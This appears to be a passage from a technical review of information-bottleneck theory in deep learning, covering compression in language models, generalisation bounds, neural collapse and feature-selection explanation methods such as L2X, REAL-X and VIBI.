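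The 1B model also fitted at first, but then its path oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound. Conklin and colleagues infer that a model needs a certain number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity. Two other model families complicate this explanation:

- SmolLM2 1.7B, which trained on 11 trillion tokens, expanded and compressed but did not approach the bound. Its smaller versions showed little compression, though their published checkpoints start late.
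- Pythia models of every size trained on the same 300 billion tokens, about 7.5% as many as OLMo2 1B. The 1.4B version compressed, while the 6.9B version was still expanding late in training.

The group attributes the larger Pythia model's result to too little training. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, but together they could explain almost any result, since a model that fails to compress can be called either too small or undertrained. To test them properly, researchers would need to vary the number of parameters and the amount of data separately and predict in advance which models will compress.

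### Information and benchmark scores

The group also compared information values with average benchmark performance for 47 fully trained open-weight models from six families. The six benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following. The table gives the rank correlations, with input and output information measured at the one-token level.

| Quantity | Correlation with performance |
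|---|---|
| Information about the input, I(X;T) | −0.38 |
| Information about the output, I(T;Y) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio I(T;Y) / I(X;T) | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The group uses the ratio to measure how close a model is to the bound. Preference information measures how much information the vectors contain about whether a response is the preferred one. It comes from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where human raters or another source of judgements marked one response as better.

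These correlations do not show that compression improves performance. The models differ in their training data, architecture and later fine-tuning, and any of these could affect both the measured information and the scores. Conklin and colleagues also report correlations adjusted for the number of parameters, but this adjustment does not account for the other differences. Models from one family often share data and methods, so the 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent observations would.

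Even taken at face value, a rank correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ranking. The group proposes using the ratio to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, but has not yet tested either use.

The strongest correlation, with preference information, can be explained by the Tulu data. The preferred response is often the more correct or relevant one, so a model needs some of the abilities that the benchmarks test to tell the two responses apart. Results for single benchmarks are consistent with this explanation. Performance on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, correlated with preference information (0.39) but had almost no correlation with the ratio (0.07).

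### How close the models are to the bound

Conklin and colleagues could not compute the true IB bound for these models because their numerical method converged only for vocabularies of up to about 50,000 tokens. They instead used the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T), which they acknowledge is generally looser.

The difference matters because the next token is usually uncertain. Suppose the current token is a or b with equal probability, and the next token repeats it 90% of the time. A vector that records the current token has 1 bit of information about the input and 0.53 bits about the output. Any representation with that much information about the output must have at least 1 bit about the input, so the vector lies on the true IB bound, but its ratio is only 0.53. Noisier representations on the same bound have higher ratios, though none can exceed 0.64.

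A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't show that a model keeps useless information, and two optimally compressed representations can have different ratios. The experiments show that some models move towards the line, but not that they become optimally compressed.

Short contexts create another problem, because the line is a true limit only if X includes everything the vector depends on. In the equally frequent sentences "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy", the token "in" is the same, so it provides no information about the vector. But a vector at "in" that retains the city has 1 bit of information about the next token, which puts it above the supposed bound when X is only the current token.

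Longer contexts reduce that problem but introduce a sampling error. If every preceding and every following sequence occurred only once in the sample, each group would contain a single vector, whether grouped by input or by output. The two information estimates would then be identical and their ratio would be exactly 1, even for an untrained model. Rare sequences could therefore be part of the reason models come closer to the line at three and four tokens. In the four-token results, some models appear to cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to this scarcity of data and to the models' closeness to the bound.

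### Whether the models lose any information

The true I(X;T) of a noise-free network is usually infinite for continuous inputs. For language models it is finite, because there are finitely many token sequences of limited length, but it may still be constant throughout training.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost always produce different vectors at the last token. Their proof covers decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and has three steps:

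1. The distance between the vectors for two prompts is an analytic function of the model's weights, which is a particularly strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it.
2. For any two prompts, some choice of weights gives different vectors, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore separate the prompts with probability 1.
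3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten the region into the thin set where two prompts coincide. The separation thus survives any finite number of steps.

The theorem requires smooth activation functions and does not cover quantised networks. Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons in six trained models and found no two prompts with the same vector. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from a layer's vectors at all positions. It works from left to right, trying tokens until one reproduces the next vector. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same task in GPT-2, the remaining difficulty is doing this efficiently.

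If the theorem holds for the OLMo2 models, their final-layer vectors identify the whole preceding text throughout training. The true I(X;T) then equals the entropy of the input, so only the estimate can fall. A fall in the estimate would reflect a change in the geometry of the representation, as in other noise-free networks.

Two different changes could lower the estimate at the one-token level. Vectors for different tokens might turn towards each other, as in the two-token example, or the vectors for one token might spread out because they depend more on the surrounding text. In the second case, "bank" would have one direction next to "river" and another next to "loan". This spread raises H(T|X), which can lower the measured information about the token even though the vectors have become more informative about its meaning.

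The data give some support to the second explanation. In models with better benchmark scores, a smaller share of the measured information was about single tokens and a larger share was about contexts of two to four tokens. The single-token share was also smaller in the larger OLMo2 models than in the 1B model. The negative correlation between input information and performance might therefore reflect better use of context.

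The title *Learning is Forgetting* also suggests a different kind of compression. Conklin points out in a companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, that training reduces tens of terabytes of text to a model of a few gigabytes, which cannot store everything word for word. This is a loss of information about the training data in the model's weights. The information plane measures how much information a vector carries about the text the model is currently processing, so a model could lose nearly all its training texts and still represent every new prompt without loss.

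### The low-entropy middle layers

Conklin and colleagues average over all layers, which hides differences between layers. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measures each layer separately with a form of the matrix-based entropy that Wickstrøm's group used for image classifiers. It compares the tokens within one prompt instead of the images in a batch. This prompt entropy is high when the token vectors spread over many directions and low when a few directions dominate.

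In Pythia 410M, prompt entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the output. The dip deepened during training and was stronger in larger Pythia models. It was much weaker in BERT, which predicts missing words from the text on both sides. An image model that predicts one patch after another also had a dip, so Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to training a model to predict the next item in a sequence.

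They then tested each layer's vectors on 32 tasks, such as sorting and grouping texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. They interpret the dip as an information bottleneck that removes noise and keeps useful features.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) later traced the dip to a more mechanical cause, the first token of the prompt. In the middle layers, the length of this token's vector can grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and they proved that one such vector is enough to force the entropy down. Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote both this paper and the study by Skean's group.

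The effect is easy to calculate for a prompt of 100 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to each other. Suppose the first vector changes and the other 99 keep length 1.

| Length of the first vector | Prompt entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.64 bits |
| 10 | 4.30 bits |
| 100 | 0.14 bits |

The entropy falls almost to zero, although the other 99 vectors have not changed. To test this explanation in a real model, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the contribution that makes the first vector grow in the first layer of LLaMA3 8B. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In models where the vector grows in several stages, they had to remove the contributions from every stage to eliminate the dip.

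This is strong evidence about the cause of low prompt entropy, but it makes the dip weaker evidence that the model discards detail from the other tokens. Soft entropy avoids this problem because it scales every vector to the same length, so a low value of one measure does not imply a low value of the other.

Researchers also disagree about whether the low-entropy layers give the best representations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32 tasks with larger models and again found the best results between 25% and 75% of the network's depth, but next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models performed poorly at classification and retrieval near the lowest entropy, at 40% to 60% of the depth. Performance recovered in later layers,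 and the best layers were usually among the last few.

Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether the vectors reflect meaning or just shared words. Each test used a sentence, a paraphrase, and a third sentence with similar words but a different meaning. A layer passed if it placed the sentence and its paraphrase closer to each other than to the third sentence. With vectors averaged over all tokens, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and recovered in later ones. A linear decoder was also least accurate at identifying the current token from the middle layers. Both wording and meaning were therefore harder to extract from these layers.

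That finding is compatible with the proof that vectors identify the entire prompt, since information can be present but hard for a simple decoder to extract. The study also casts doubt on the idea that entropy explains good or bad performance. In one model, where every token can draw on the whole text, including later tokens, entropy stayed roughly constant across the layers, but performance still had a similar weak region in the middle.

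### Other phases during pre-training

Expansion and contraction also appear in measures that involve neither axis of the information plane. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, took the last token's vector from about 10,000 texts and calculated the effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the vectors vary. They found three phases in OLMo2 and Pythia models:

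- The vectors rapidly collapse onto a few directions while the size of the training steps is still increasing.
- The effective rank grows two- to threefold. During this phase, the models' predictions increasingly match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data.
- The variation becomes concentrated in fewer directions again. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, comes during this phase.

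These phases occurred even in models with fewer than a billion parameters. That conflicts with any general claim that small models cannot compress, though effective rank and soft entropy measure different things. The number of phases is uncertain. Li and colleagues saw signs of further expansion and contraction late in the training of OLMo2 7B, and *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* reports that models repeatedly alternate between memorisation and compression during pre-training.

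Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear model, which suggests a cause other than the random diffusion proposed in 2017. The effective rank grew as the model first learned to separate the frequent tokens. The model then had to fit the rare tokens into the same limited number of dimensions, which it did mainly by strengthening directions that were already dominant. The late contraction disappeared when all tokens were equally frequent or when the model had enough dimensions for all of them. The effective rank only grew when the model was trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy.

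They call their findings on large models primarily correlational. One of their experiments shows why contraction should not be equated with discarding information. When they removed the ten directions with the most variation from Pythia 1B's vectors, accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, barely changed, from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 22.5%, so the model still depended on the many directions in which its vectors varied less.

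## Proofs that link compression to generalisation

None of the experiments so far explains why a network that discards information about its inputs should do better on new ones. Tishby and Zaslavsky's 2015 argument for this depended on a substitution they had not proved valid. Later theorems show that, under certain conditions, a representation with little information about the input limits the gap between training and test error. They don't show that good generalisation requires compression or results from it.

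### The input compression bound

Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby stated the best-known bound of this kind in a 2019 manuscript, which became a chapter of the thesis. For n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap² ≤ [2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)] / (2n).

The generalisation error, or gap, is the difference between training loss and expected loss, with losses scaled between 0 and 1. The theorem applies to inputs with a very large number of parts, such as pixels, each of which depends directly on only a few neighbours. It also assumes that labels are never completely certain.

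The proof is a counting argument:

1. For a single classifier chosen in advance, the average loss on n random examples is probably close to the expected loss. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that they differ by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n).
2. Training selects one classifier from many candidates, and some of these may do well on the examples by luck. Multiplying the chance by the number of candidates, |H|, covers them all. Setting the result equal to δ gives ε² = [log |H| + log(2/δ)] / (2n).
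3. There are 2ᴷ ways to give K different inputs one of two labels, so log₂ |H| is K.
4. Most conceivable inputs practically never occur. Nearly all the probability belongs to a "typical set" of about 2^H(X) inputs, all roughly equally likely.
5. The representation merges about 2^H(X|T) typical inputs into each code. This leaves 2^H(X) / 2^H(X|T) = 2^I(X;T) codes to label, and this number takes the place of K.

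This table evaluates the bound for the 2017 task, with δ = 0.05. The largest training sets in that task had about 3,482 patterns.

| I(X;T) | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|
| 12 bits | 0.77 |
| 6 bits | 0.10 |
| 1 bit | 0.03 |

The limit for 12 bits is useless, because a network that memorised its training patterns and guessed on all others would have a gap of only about 0.5. The limit for 6 bits is informative, and 6 bits are enough to identify a pattern's orbit and so to predict its label as well as possible. (The formula leaves out a factor of ln 2 from step 3, which would lower the first two limits to 0.64 and 0.08.)

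Each bit of compression has about the same effect as doubling the training set. In the 2015 argument, it had the same effect as quadrupling it. But the benefit starts only when I(X;T) falls below about log₂ 2n, where n is the number of training examples. That threshold is 12.8 bits here and 16.9 bits for the 60,000 training images of MNIST.

If I(X;T) is infinite, so is the bound, and the theorem does not constrain the generalisation gap. Shwartz-Ziv and co-workers avoid this by treating all values as rounded to the computer's precision. I(X;T) then equals H(X) in most layers, so the bound is the same for all those layers at every epoch. Using a binned estimate instead would give a bound for a different network, one that computes with the binned values.

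### Two problems with the counting

Step 4 is heuristic. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) points out that the result about typical sets holds in the limit of infinitely many parts. As the number of parts grows, the entropy of the input normally grows without limit too, which makes the bound meaningless.

Having many parts does not guarantee that an input will be typical if the entropy stays finite. Their example is an input of 2³⁰ (about a billion) independent binary digits, each of which is 1 with probability 2⁻³⁰. A typical input would have exactly one 1, but only 37% of inputs do. Another 37% have none, and 26% have two or more.

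Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues proved a bound without this step. For a classifier with two labels whose input has entropy H, a gap below ε is guaranteed with probability 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least

[2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)] / ε².

The division by ε in the exponent greatly increases the number of examples required. For a 6-bit input and a gap of 0.1, the heuristic bound requires about 3,400 examples and the rigorous one more than 2³⁶⁰.

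The larger number covers the worst case, in which a few inputs are common and a great many are rare. Suppose one input has a probability of 99%, and 2⁹² others share the remaining 1% equally. The entropy is about 1 bit, but seeing half of the rare inputs would take more than 2⁹¹ examples. A classifier that ignores them is wrong at most 1% of the time, so they matter only if the error must be below 1%. If a representation has 64 equally likely codes, the simple count is correct and the heuristic bound holds.

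The other problem is more serious because it remains even when all codes are equally likely. Step 5 treats the representation as chosen before anyone saw the training data, but a deep network learns its representation from those data. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues describe an encoder (the part of a network that computes T) that outputs the correct label for every training input and an arbitrary label for every other input. T then contains at most 1 bit of information about the input. With 3,482 examples from a task with far more possible inputs, the compression bound would limit the gap to 0.03, but the actual gap could be 0.5.

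Shwartz-Ziv and co-workers acknowledged that a learned representation could overfit in this way. They replied that the diffusion phase of SGD prevents such overfitting, but they did not prove it. Saxe's group had already disputed the role of diffusion.

### A bound for learned representations

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, call the 2019 proof incomplete and prove a bound that allows for learning. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and smaller terms, it is

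gap ≲ √( [I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)] / n ).

The first term is the information about the input beyond the label. In the four-picture example, it is 1 bit for the identity code and 0 for the class-only code. This term is a better target for compression than I(X;T), which can't reach zero unless the representation also loses all information about the label.

In the second term, S is the training set and φ is the trained encoder. I(φ;S) measures how much information the encoder contains about the particular examples used to train it. The memorising encoder shows why the bound needs this term. For this encoder, the first term is at most 1 bit, but the encoder stores at least about one bit for every training example, so I(φ;S)/n is around 1 or more and the bound no longer guarantees a small gap. If someone reuses an encoder trained on other data, such as a public image collection, the second term is zero.

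The bound holds for every layer, so the layer with the lowest value gives the tightest bound. At the input, the second term is zero because there are no trained weights, and the first term equals H(X|Y). In deeper layers, the first term shrinks and the second grows. At the output, a version of the bound with only the second term applies.

Information is in the exponent of the 2019 bound but not in the bound by Kawaguchi and colleagues. They limit how far the codes' frequencies in the training sample can differ from their true frequencies, instead of counting the ways to label K codes, and this replaces K with log K.

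This improvement is smaller than it looks, because the omitted factors don't change with n but can still depend on the task and the network. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ equally likely inputs, half with each label, a fixed encoder that passes every input on unchanged, and a million training examples. The later layers could memorise the examples and guess on everything else, giving a generalisation gap of about 0.5. The main part of the formula gives √(39 ln 2 / 1,000,000), or about 0.005, so the omitted factors must account for a roughly hundredfold difference.

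Kawaguchi and colleagues also cover the case where the information is infinite. They replace the representation with a binned version and add 2C to the bound, where C is the most that binning can change the loss on any input. Wider bins lower the information but raise C, so they don't necessarily tighten the bound.

### How well the bound predicts the gap

In one experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 216 small networks to sort points in a plane into five classes. They held the estimated I(X;T) at 1.5, about half its usual value, to see whether anything else predicted the generalisation gap. An upper-bound estimate of I(X;T), which still varied, had a linear correlation of 0.37 with the gap. Replacing I(X;T) with I(X;T|Y) and adding the encoder term raised the correlation only to 0.41.

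The larger experiment used 540 ResNets, each trained on 15,000 images from CIFAR-10. The networks differed in architecture, weight decay and batch size. The table gives the correlations with the gap in loss.

| Quantity | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;T), average over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| I(X;T), lowest value of any layer | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Information about the training set in all the weights | 0.54 | 0.29 |
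| I(X;T\|Y) + I(φ;S), lowest value of any layer | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The sum in the bound is clearly the best linear predictor, but it ranks the networks hardly better than the average I(X;T) does. With a simpler estimate of the encoder term, it ranked them slightly worse (0.843 against 0.848). The information estimates also depend on noise that the group added only for the analysis. They chose the noise level partly so that the estimate would fall from layer to layer.

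These correlations support using the bound to predict which networks will have larger gaps. They do not show whether its value is close to the actual gap, since a bound can be far too high for every network and still rank them well. A network can also have a small gap and low accuracy. If its representation maps every input to the same code, the representation carries no information about the input and the gap is zero on average, but the network can do no better than chance.

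### Networks that discard nothing

Some networks classify well although their hidden layers lose no information by design. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon introduced one of them, i-RevNet, in 2018. Such networks typically split their values into two halves, a and b, and compute

(a, b) → (b, a + F(b)),

where F can be any function, including a stack of ordinary layers. Anyone who has the result can recover b directly and then subtract F(b) to get a. If F squares its input, for example, (3, 5) becomes (5, 28), and 28 − 5² gives back the 3. F itself need not be invertible, so the layers can be as flexible as those of other networks.

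I(X;T) therefore stays at its maximum through all these layers, whatever the weights. Only the final stage, which turns the last representation into a label, discards information. Every classifier has to do this, since a choice between ten labels can carry at most 3.3 bits.

In the thesis, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby accept that i-RevNet performs as well as the best networks. They suggest that its layers gradually separate relevant from irrelevant components, so that the final step can drop the irrelevant ones. This is plausible but differs from their 2017 explanation, because separation makes the label easier to extract without changing either coordinate of the information plane.

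Invertible networks can generalise well without contradicting the theorems. In their hidden layers, I(X;T|Y) equals H(X|Y), its highest possible value, so the compression term gives no useful guarantee. The actual generalisation gap can still be small, because the theorems only limit how large it can be.

In these theorems, compression is part of a sufficient condition for a small generalisation gap. If the information terms are low enough relative to n, the gap must be small. Compression would be necessary only if the gap were large whenever the information was high, and invertible networks are counterexamples to that. Kawaguchi and colleagues write that controlling the bottleneck "is not the only or necessary way" to control generalisation errors, and Geiger concludes from the experiments that a good representation does not have to be minimal.

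Neither the bound nor a correlation between compression and generalisation would show that compression causes better generalisation. If weight decay both lowered I(X;T|Y) and kept a network from memorising its training examples, the bound would hold and compressed networks would generalise better, even if compression contributed nothing. Testing for a causal effect requires changing the compression while keeping everything else the same. Goldfeld's group came fairly close to this by constraining the weights, which removed the compression without harming generalisation.

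### Neural collapse as a common cause

If compression and generalisation do not cause each other, something else may produce both. In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) propose that this common cause is the shrinking of each class towards its mean, the first property of neural collapse. They also use it to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data but performs poorly on new data for a long time before abruptly improving.

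Their central quantity is V, the average squared distance between a representation and the mean of its class, over all possible inputs. They first divide the representations by the length of the longest one, so uniform shrinking has no effect. They then add Gaussian noise of variance σ² for the analysis and prove that

I(X;T|Y) ≤ V / (2σ²),

measured in natural units of 1.44 bits. A second theorem limits the test error. For two classes with the same V, it becomes

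error ≤ 1 / (1 + m²/V),

where m is the distance from each class mean to the decision boundary, if the boundary passes through the origin and each mean is on the correct side. The table shows both limits for m = 0.5 and σ = 0.1.

| V | Limit on I(X;T\|Y) | Limit on the test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18.0 bits | 50% |
| 0.04 | 2.9 bits | 14% |
| 0.01 | 0.7 bits | 4% |

Clustering each class more tightly lowers both limits, but neither quantity has to affect the other. The first limit depends on σ, which the researcher chooses. It also assumes that the noise stays fixed relative to the longest representation, which was not true of the models by Adilova and colleagues that learned their own noise level.

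Sakamoto and Sato also explain why compression might come late. They prove that gradient descent needs on the order of (1/η) log(1/ε₁) steps to reduce the training loss to ε₁, where η is the step size. Reducing the within-class variance on the training set to about ε₁ + ε₂ takes on the order of (1/(λη)) log(1/ε₂) steps, where λ is the strength of weight decay. If λ is 0.01 and ε₁ = ε₂, this takes about a hundred times as many steps, ignoring constants. Another theorem bounds the difference between the within-class variance on the training set and V. The bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples per class, but it also depends on the size of the weights.

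This account does not depend on the random steps of SGD, because the theorem is about gradient descent on the whole training set. But it assumes weight decay, which the 2017 experiment did not use, so it can't explain the original compression phase. Sakamoto and Sato leave collapse without weight decay as an open question. The proof also assumes a squared loss, smooth activation functions, layers of suitable widths and particular starting weights.

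They tested the idea on MNIST with ReLU networks whose starting weights were eight times the usual size, a known way to produce grokking. In a run with weight decay of 0.01, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 88% on the test images after 100,000 steps. The variance within classes fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network fitted the training data. With stronger weight decay, test accuracy rose earlier, and the variance within classes and the estimate of I(X;T|Y) fell earlier.

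The order of events fits the theory, although the information fell slightly later than the variance at the two strongest settings. Some information estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, but a different measure of dependence showed the same trend. The experiment still can't establish a common cause, because weight decay affects much else besides the spread of the classes.

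Both main theorems are again upper bounds, so tight classes are sufficient for a low error under the stated conditions but not necessary. Adilova and colleagues point out that reversible networks and Parseval networks, which are trained to keep their weights orthogonal, have very little capacity for neural collapse and still generalise as well as the best networks.

### An alternative without mutual information

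Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, objects to information-bottleneck explanations on practical grounds: mutual information is very hard to estimate in representations with many dimensions. Qi instead treats every learning task as estimating the probabilities of the outputs for each input, and measures uncertainty with a generalised entropy,

Ent(Y) = average of Φ(Y) − Φ(average of Y),

where Φ is a convex function. One choice of Φ gives the ordinary entropy of a label, and another gives half the variance.

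Qi's bounds on the generalisation error depend on the largest possible loss, the generalised entropy that relates a model's features to the labels, and the information that the model loses through irreversible steps. Information loss therefore remains part of the explanation, although Qi rejects the usual way of measuring it. Like the earlier bounds, these limit the error, and a reversible network can generalise well without losing information.

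## Explaining one prediction with information: L2X and bottleneck attribution

The theorems and the information plane concern averages over all inputs, so neither can explain why a classifier gave its answer for one photograph or film review. Two methods use mutual information to explain single predictions. L2X, short for "learning to explain", selects the few parts of an input that carry the most information about a model's output. Bottleneck attribution adds noise inside a trained network to find which parts of an image the network does not need.

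### How L2X chooses features

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, start from a trained model that turns an input x into label probabilities P(y|x). In their method Y is the model's output, whether or not it is correct. A second network, the selector, reads the input and chooses a set S of k features, such as ten words of a review. Its task is to

maximise I(X_S;Y), with S chosen separately for each input,

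where X_S stands for the values of the selected features. The user sets k. With two possible labels this information is at most 1 bit, so the problem of infinite values does not arise.

Chen and colleagues proved that the best selector picks, for each input, the set with the smallest value of

Σ P(y|x) log₂ [1 / P(y|x_S)],

where the sum runs over the labels. This is the average length of a message that reports the model's output, in a code designed for someone who knows only the selected features. Suppose a model gives a review a 90% probability of being positive, and the selector may choose one word.

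| Word | Probability of "positive" given only this word | Message length |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 80% | 0.52 bits |
| plot | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| dull | 20% | 2.12 bits |

The selector picks "superb" and would pick "dull" last, although "dull" may also have affected the model by keeping the probability below 100%. L2X therefore selects evidence that supports the output and leaves out evidence against it.

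### The lower bound and the relaxed choice

Nobody knows P(y|x_S) for every possible set of features. L2X replaces it with Q(y|x_S), the output of a third network, the predictor. The predictor receives the whole input with the unselected features set to zero, so one network can handle every set. For any Q,

I(X_S;Y) = H(Y) + average of log P(Y|X_S) ≥ H(Y) + average of log Q(Y|X_S).

The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q. Since H(Y) does not depend on the selection, training only has to raise the average of log Q.

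The other difficulty is the choice itself. There are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 10 words out of 400, and an all-or-nothing choice has no slope for gradient descent to follow. L2X uses a soft version during training:

1. The selector assigns each feature i a probability pᵢ.
2. The method adds a random number Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ) to log pᵢ, with uᵢ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Taking the feature with the highest sum would select feature i with probability exactly pᵢ.
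3. Instead of taking the highest, it gives every feature a weight, Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ).
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 k times and keeps each feature's largest weight, Vᵢ.
5. It multiplies each feature by its Vᵢ and passes the result to the predictor.

Chen and colleagues set the temperature τ to 0.1, which pushes most weights close to 0 or 1, but some still fall in between. For example, in a choice between two features whose sums differ by 0.2, the feature with the smaller sum still gets a weight of 0.12.

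The selector and the predictor train together. The selector then runs once on each new input, and the k features with the highest scores are the explanation. LIME and SHAP, two older methods that fit a simple model around each input, have to run the original model thousands of times per explanation.

### Synthetic data and film reviews

Chen's group first tested L2X on four synthetic tasks whose relevant features they knew. In one, the label depended on the product of two features, neither of which was informative alone. In another, the first feature determined whether the label depended on features 2 to 5 or on features 6 to 9. They trained a network on each task and checked how highly six methods, including L2X, ranked the relevant features for 10,000 inputs. L2X was best on the switching task and one other. It tied with SHAP and DeepLIFT on the product task, and all six methods were almost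 perfect on the remaining task. The researchers gave L2X some help by setting k to the true number of relevant features.

The text experiments used IMDB film reviews and a convolutional network that correctly classified 90% of them as positive or negative. When the network received only the ten words L2X selected, it gave the same answer as for the full review in over 90% of cases. People who read only these words agreed with the network on 84.4% of 500 reviews, about as often as people who read whole reviews (83.3%). A second network processes a review sentence by sentence. When it received only one selected sentence, it gave the same answer as for the full review in about 85% of cases, and people who read only that sentence agreed with the network 77.4% of the time.

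When a network saw only four of the 49 patches in each image of a handwritten 3 or 8, it gave the same answer as it did for the full image 95.8% of the time. In all these tests, the original model, rather than the predictor trained alongside the selector, classified the reduced inputs.

### Selectors that encode the answer

The predictor's own accuracy can be misleading. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X on MNIST with a limit of one pixel per image, and its predictor recognised 96.0% of the digits. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits that well. The selector had recognised the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the position of the selected pixel.

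A version of the four pictures shows how this works. Each picture has two features with values of +1 or −1, which are equal for cats and opposite for dogs. As in the earlier two-neuron layer, only the two features together determine the class. But a selector can choose the first feature for every cat and the second for every dog. The predictor then receives (±1, 0) for cats and (0, ±1) for dogs, so the position of the zero identifies the class. The training objective reaches its maximum, as if the selected value carried 1 bit about the class, although it carries none.

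The lower bound fails here because it compares Q with the probability of the label given only the selected values, whereas the predictor learns the probability given both those values and the fact that the selector chose them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the objective has its information-theoretic meaning only if the predictor matches P(y|x_S). *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) interprets the same objective as a lower bound on the likelihood of a model that combines selector and predictor. The mathematics is sound under that interpretation, but the selector can raise the likelihood as effectively by encoding the label in its choice of features as by choosing features whose values are informative.

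Jethani and colleagues proved that the problem affects, in general, methods that train the two networks together and penalise each selected feature. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal selector never chooses more than one feature. Such methods also tend to leave out features that only determine which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, for example, a blood test for troponin may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can choose the right image and omit the blood test, because the choice of image already reveals the test result. On three synthetic tasks with a feature of this kind, L2X selected that feature for 24%, 31% and 62% of inputs.

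Their alternative, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections that keep each feature with 50% probability. The predictor therefore cannot learn a code, and the selector has to choose features whose values are informative. They trained a separate network, EVAL-X, in the same way to score any method's selections. The table shows the results on MNIST, including those for INVASE, a relative of L2X that chooses how many features to select.

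| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X has an advantage in this comparison because its predictor and EVAL-X share a training objective. The 11.4% is also uncertain, since EVAL-X was trained on random selections that keep about half of the 784 pixels, and almost none of them kept only one pixel. Independent support comes from two radiologists, who ranked four methods' explanations for 50 chest X-rays, with the order of the methods varied. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

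EVAL-X only partly solves the problem. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define encoding through conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes if knowing which features it selected still helps to predict the label once their values are known. They proved that EVAL-X and two other scores do not reliably rank explanations without encoding above those with it. One of the other two, ROAR, retrains a model on the masked inputs, so that model can learn the code. They also developed a score, STRIPE-X, that does rank the explanations reliably.

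The IMDB results are less vulnerable to the simplest kind of code, because the original network never trained with the selector. The selector could still classify the whole review first and then pick words that match its predicted label, whether or not those words led to the prediction. Encoding can also occur in explanations from language models, as Puli and colleagues found when they applied STRIPE-X to explanations of the sentiment of film reviews.

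### VIBI: a penalty on the selection

L2X limits the number of features but not the information they carry. Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, added the missing half of the information bottleneck. Their method, VIBI, maximises

I(T;Y) − β I(X;T),

where T is the selected part of the input and Y is again the model's output. A larger β means more compression here, the reverse of its role in the 1999 formula. Setting β to 0 gives L2X.

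Bang and colleagues wanted to avoid redundant explanations, such as choosing the word "great" twice. However, the penalty they compute is D[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)], where z is the selection and r is a fixed distribution over selections. It limits how much information the *choice* of features carries about the input, regardless of what the words mean. An encoding selector relies on this same information, so the penalty should make encoding harder. The penalty would have to be strong to prevent encoding altogether, since a code for ten digits needs only 3.3 bits.

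Their experiments also showed that soft selection leaks information about the unselected patches. On MNIST, with four patches per image, L2X's predictor matched the original model on 95.3% of images when it received the soft weights, but on only 65.0% when the unselected patches were set to zero. Multiplying a patch by 0.01 makes it faint but removes no information, because the rescaling is invertible. VIBI's match rate fell less, from 94.8% to 77.5%, and was higher than L2X's in nine of ten settings when the unselected patches were set to zero.

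In one test, people saw five words from a review and had to infer the model's answer as positive, negative or neutral. They were right for 44.7% of reviews with VIBI's words and 35.6% with L2X's. L2X's result was close to the 33% expected from random guessing and far worse than in its original test, which used ten words and a different network.

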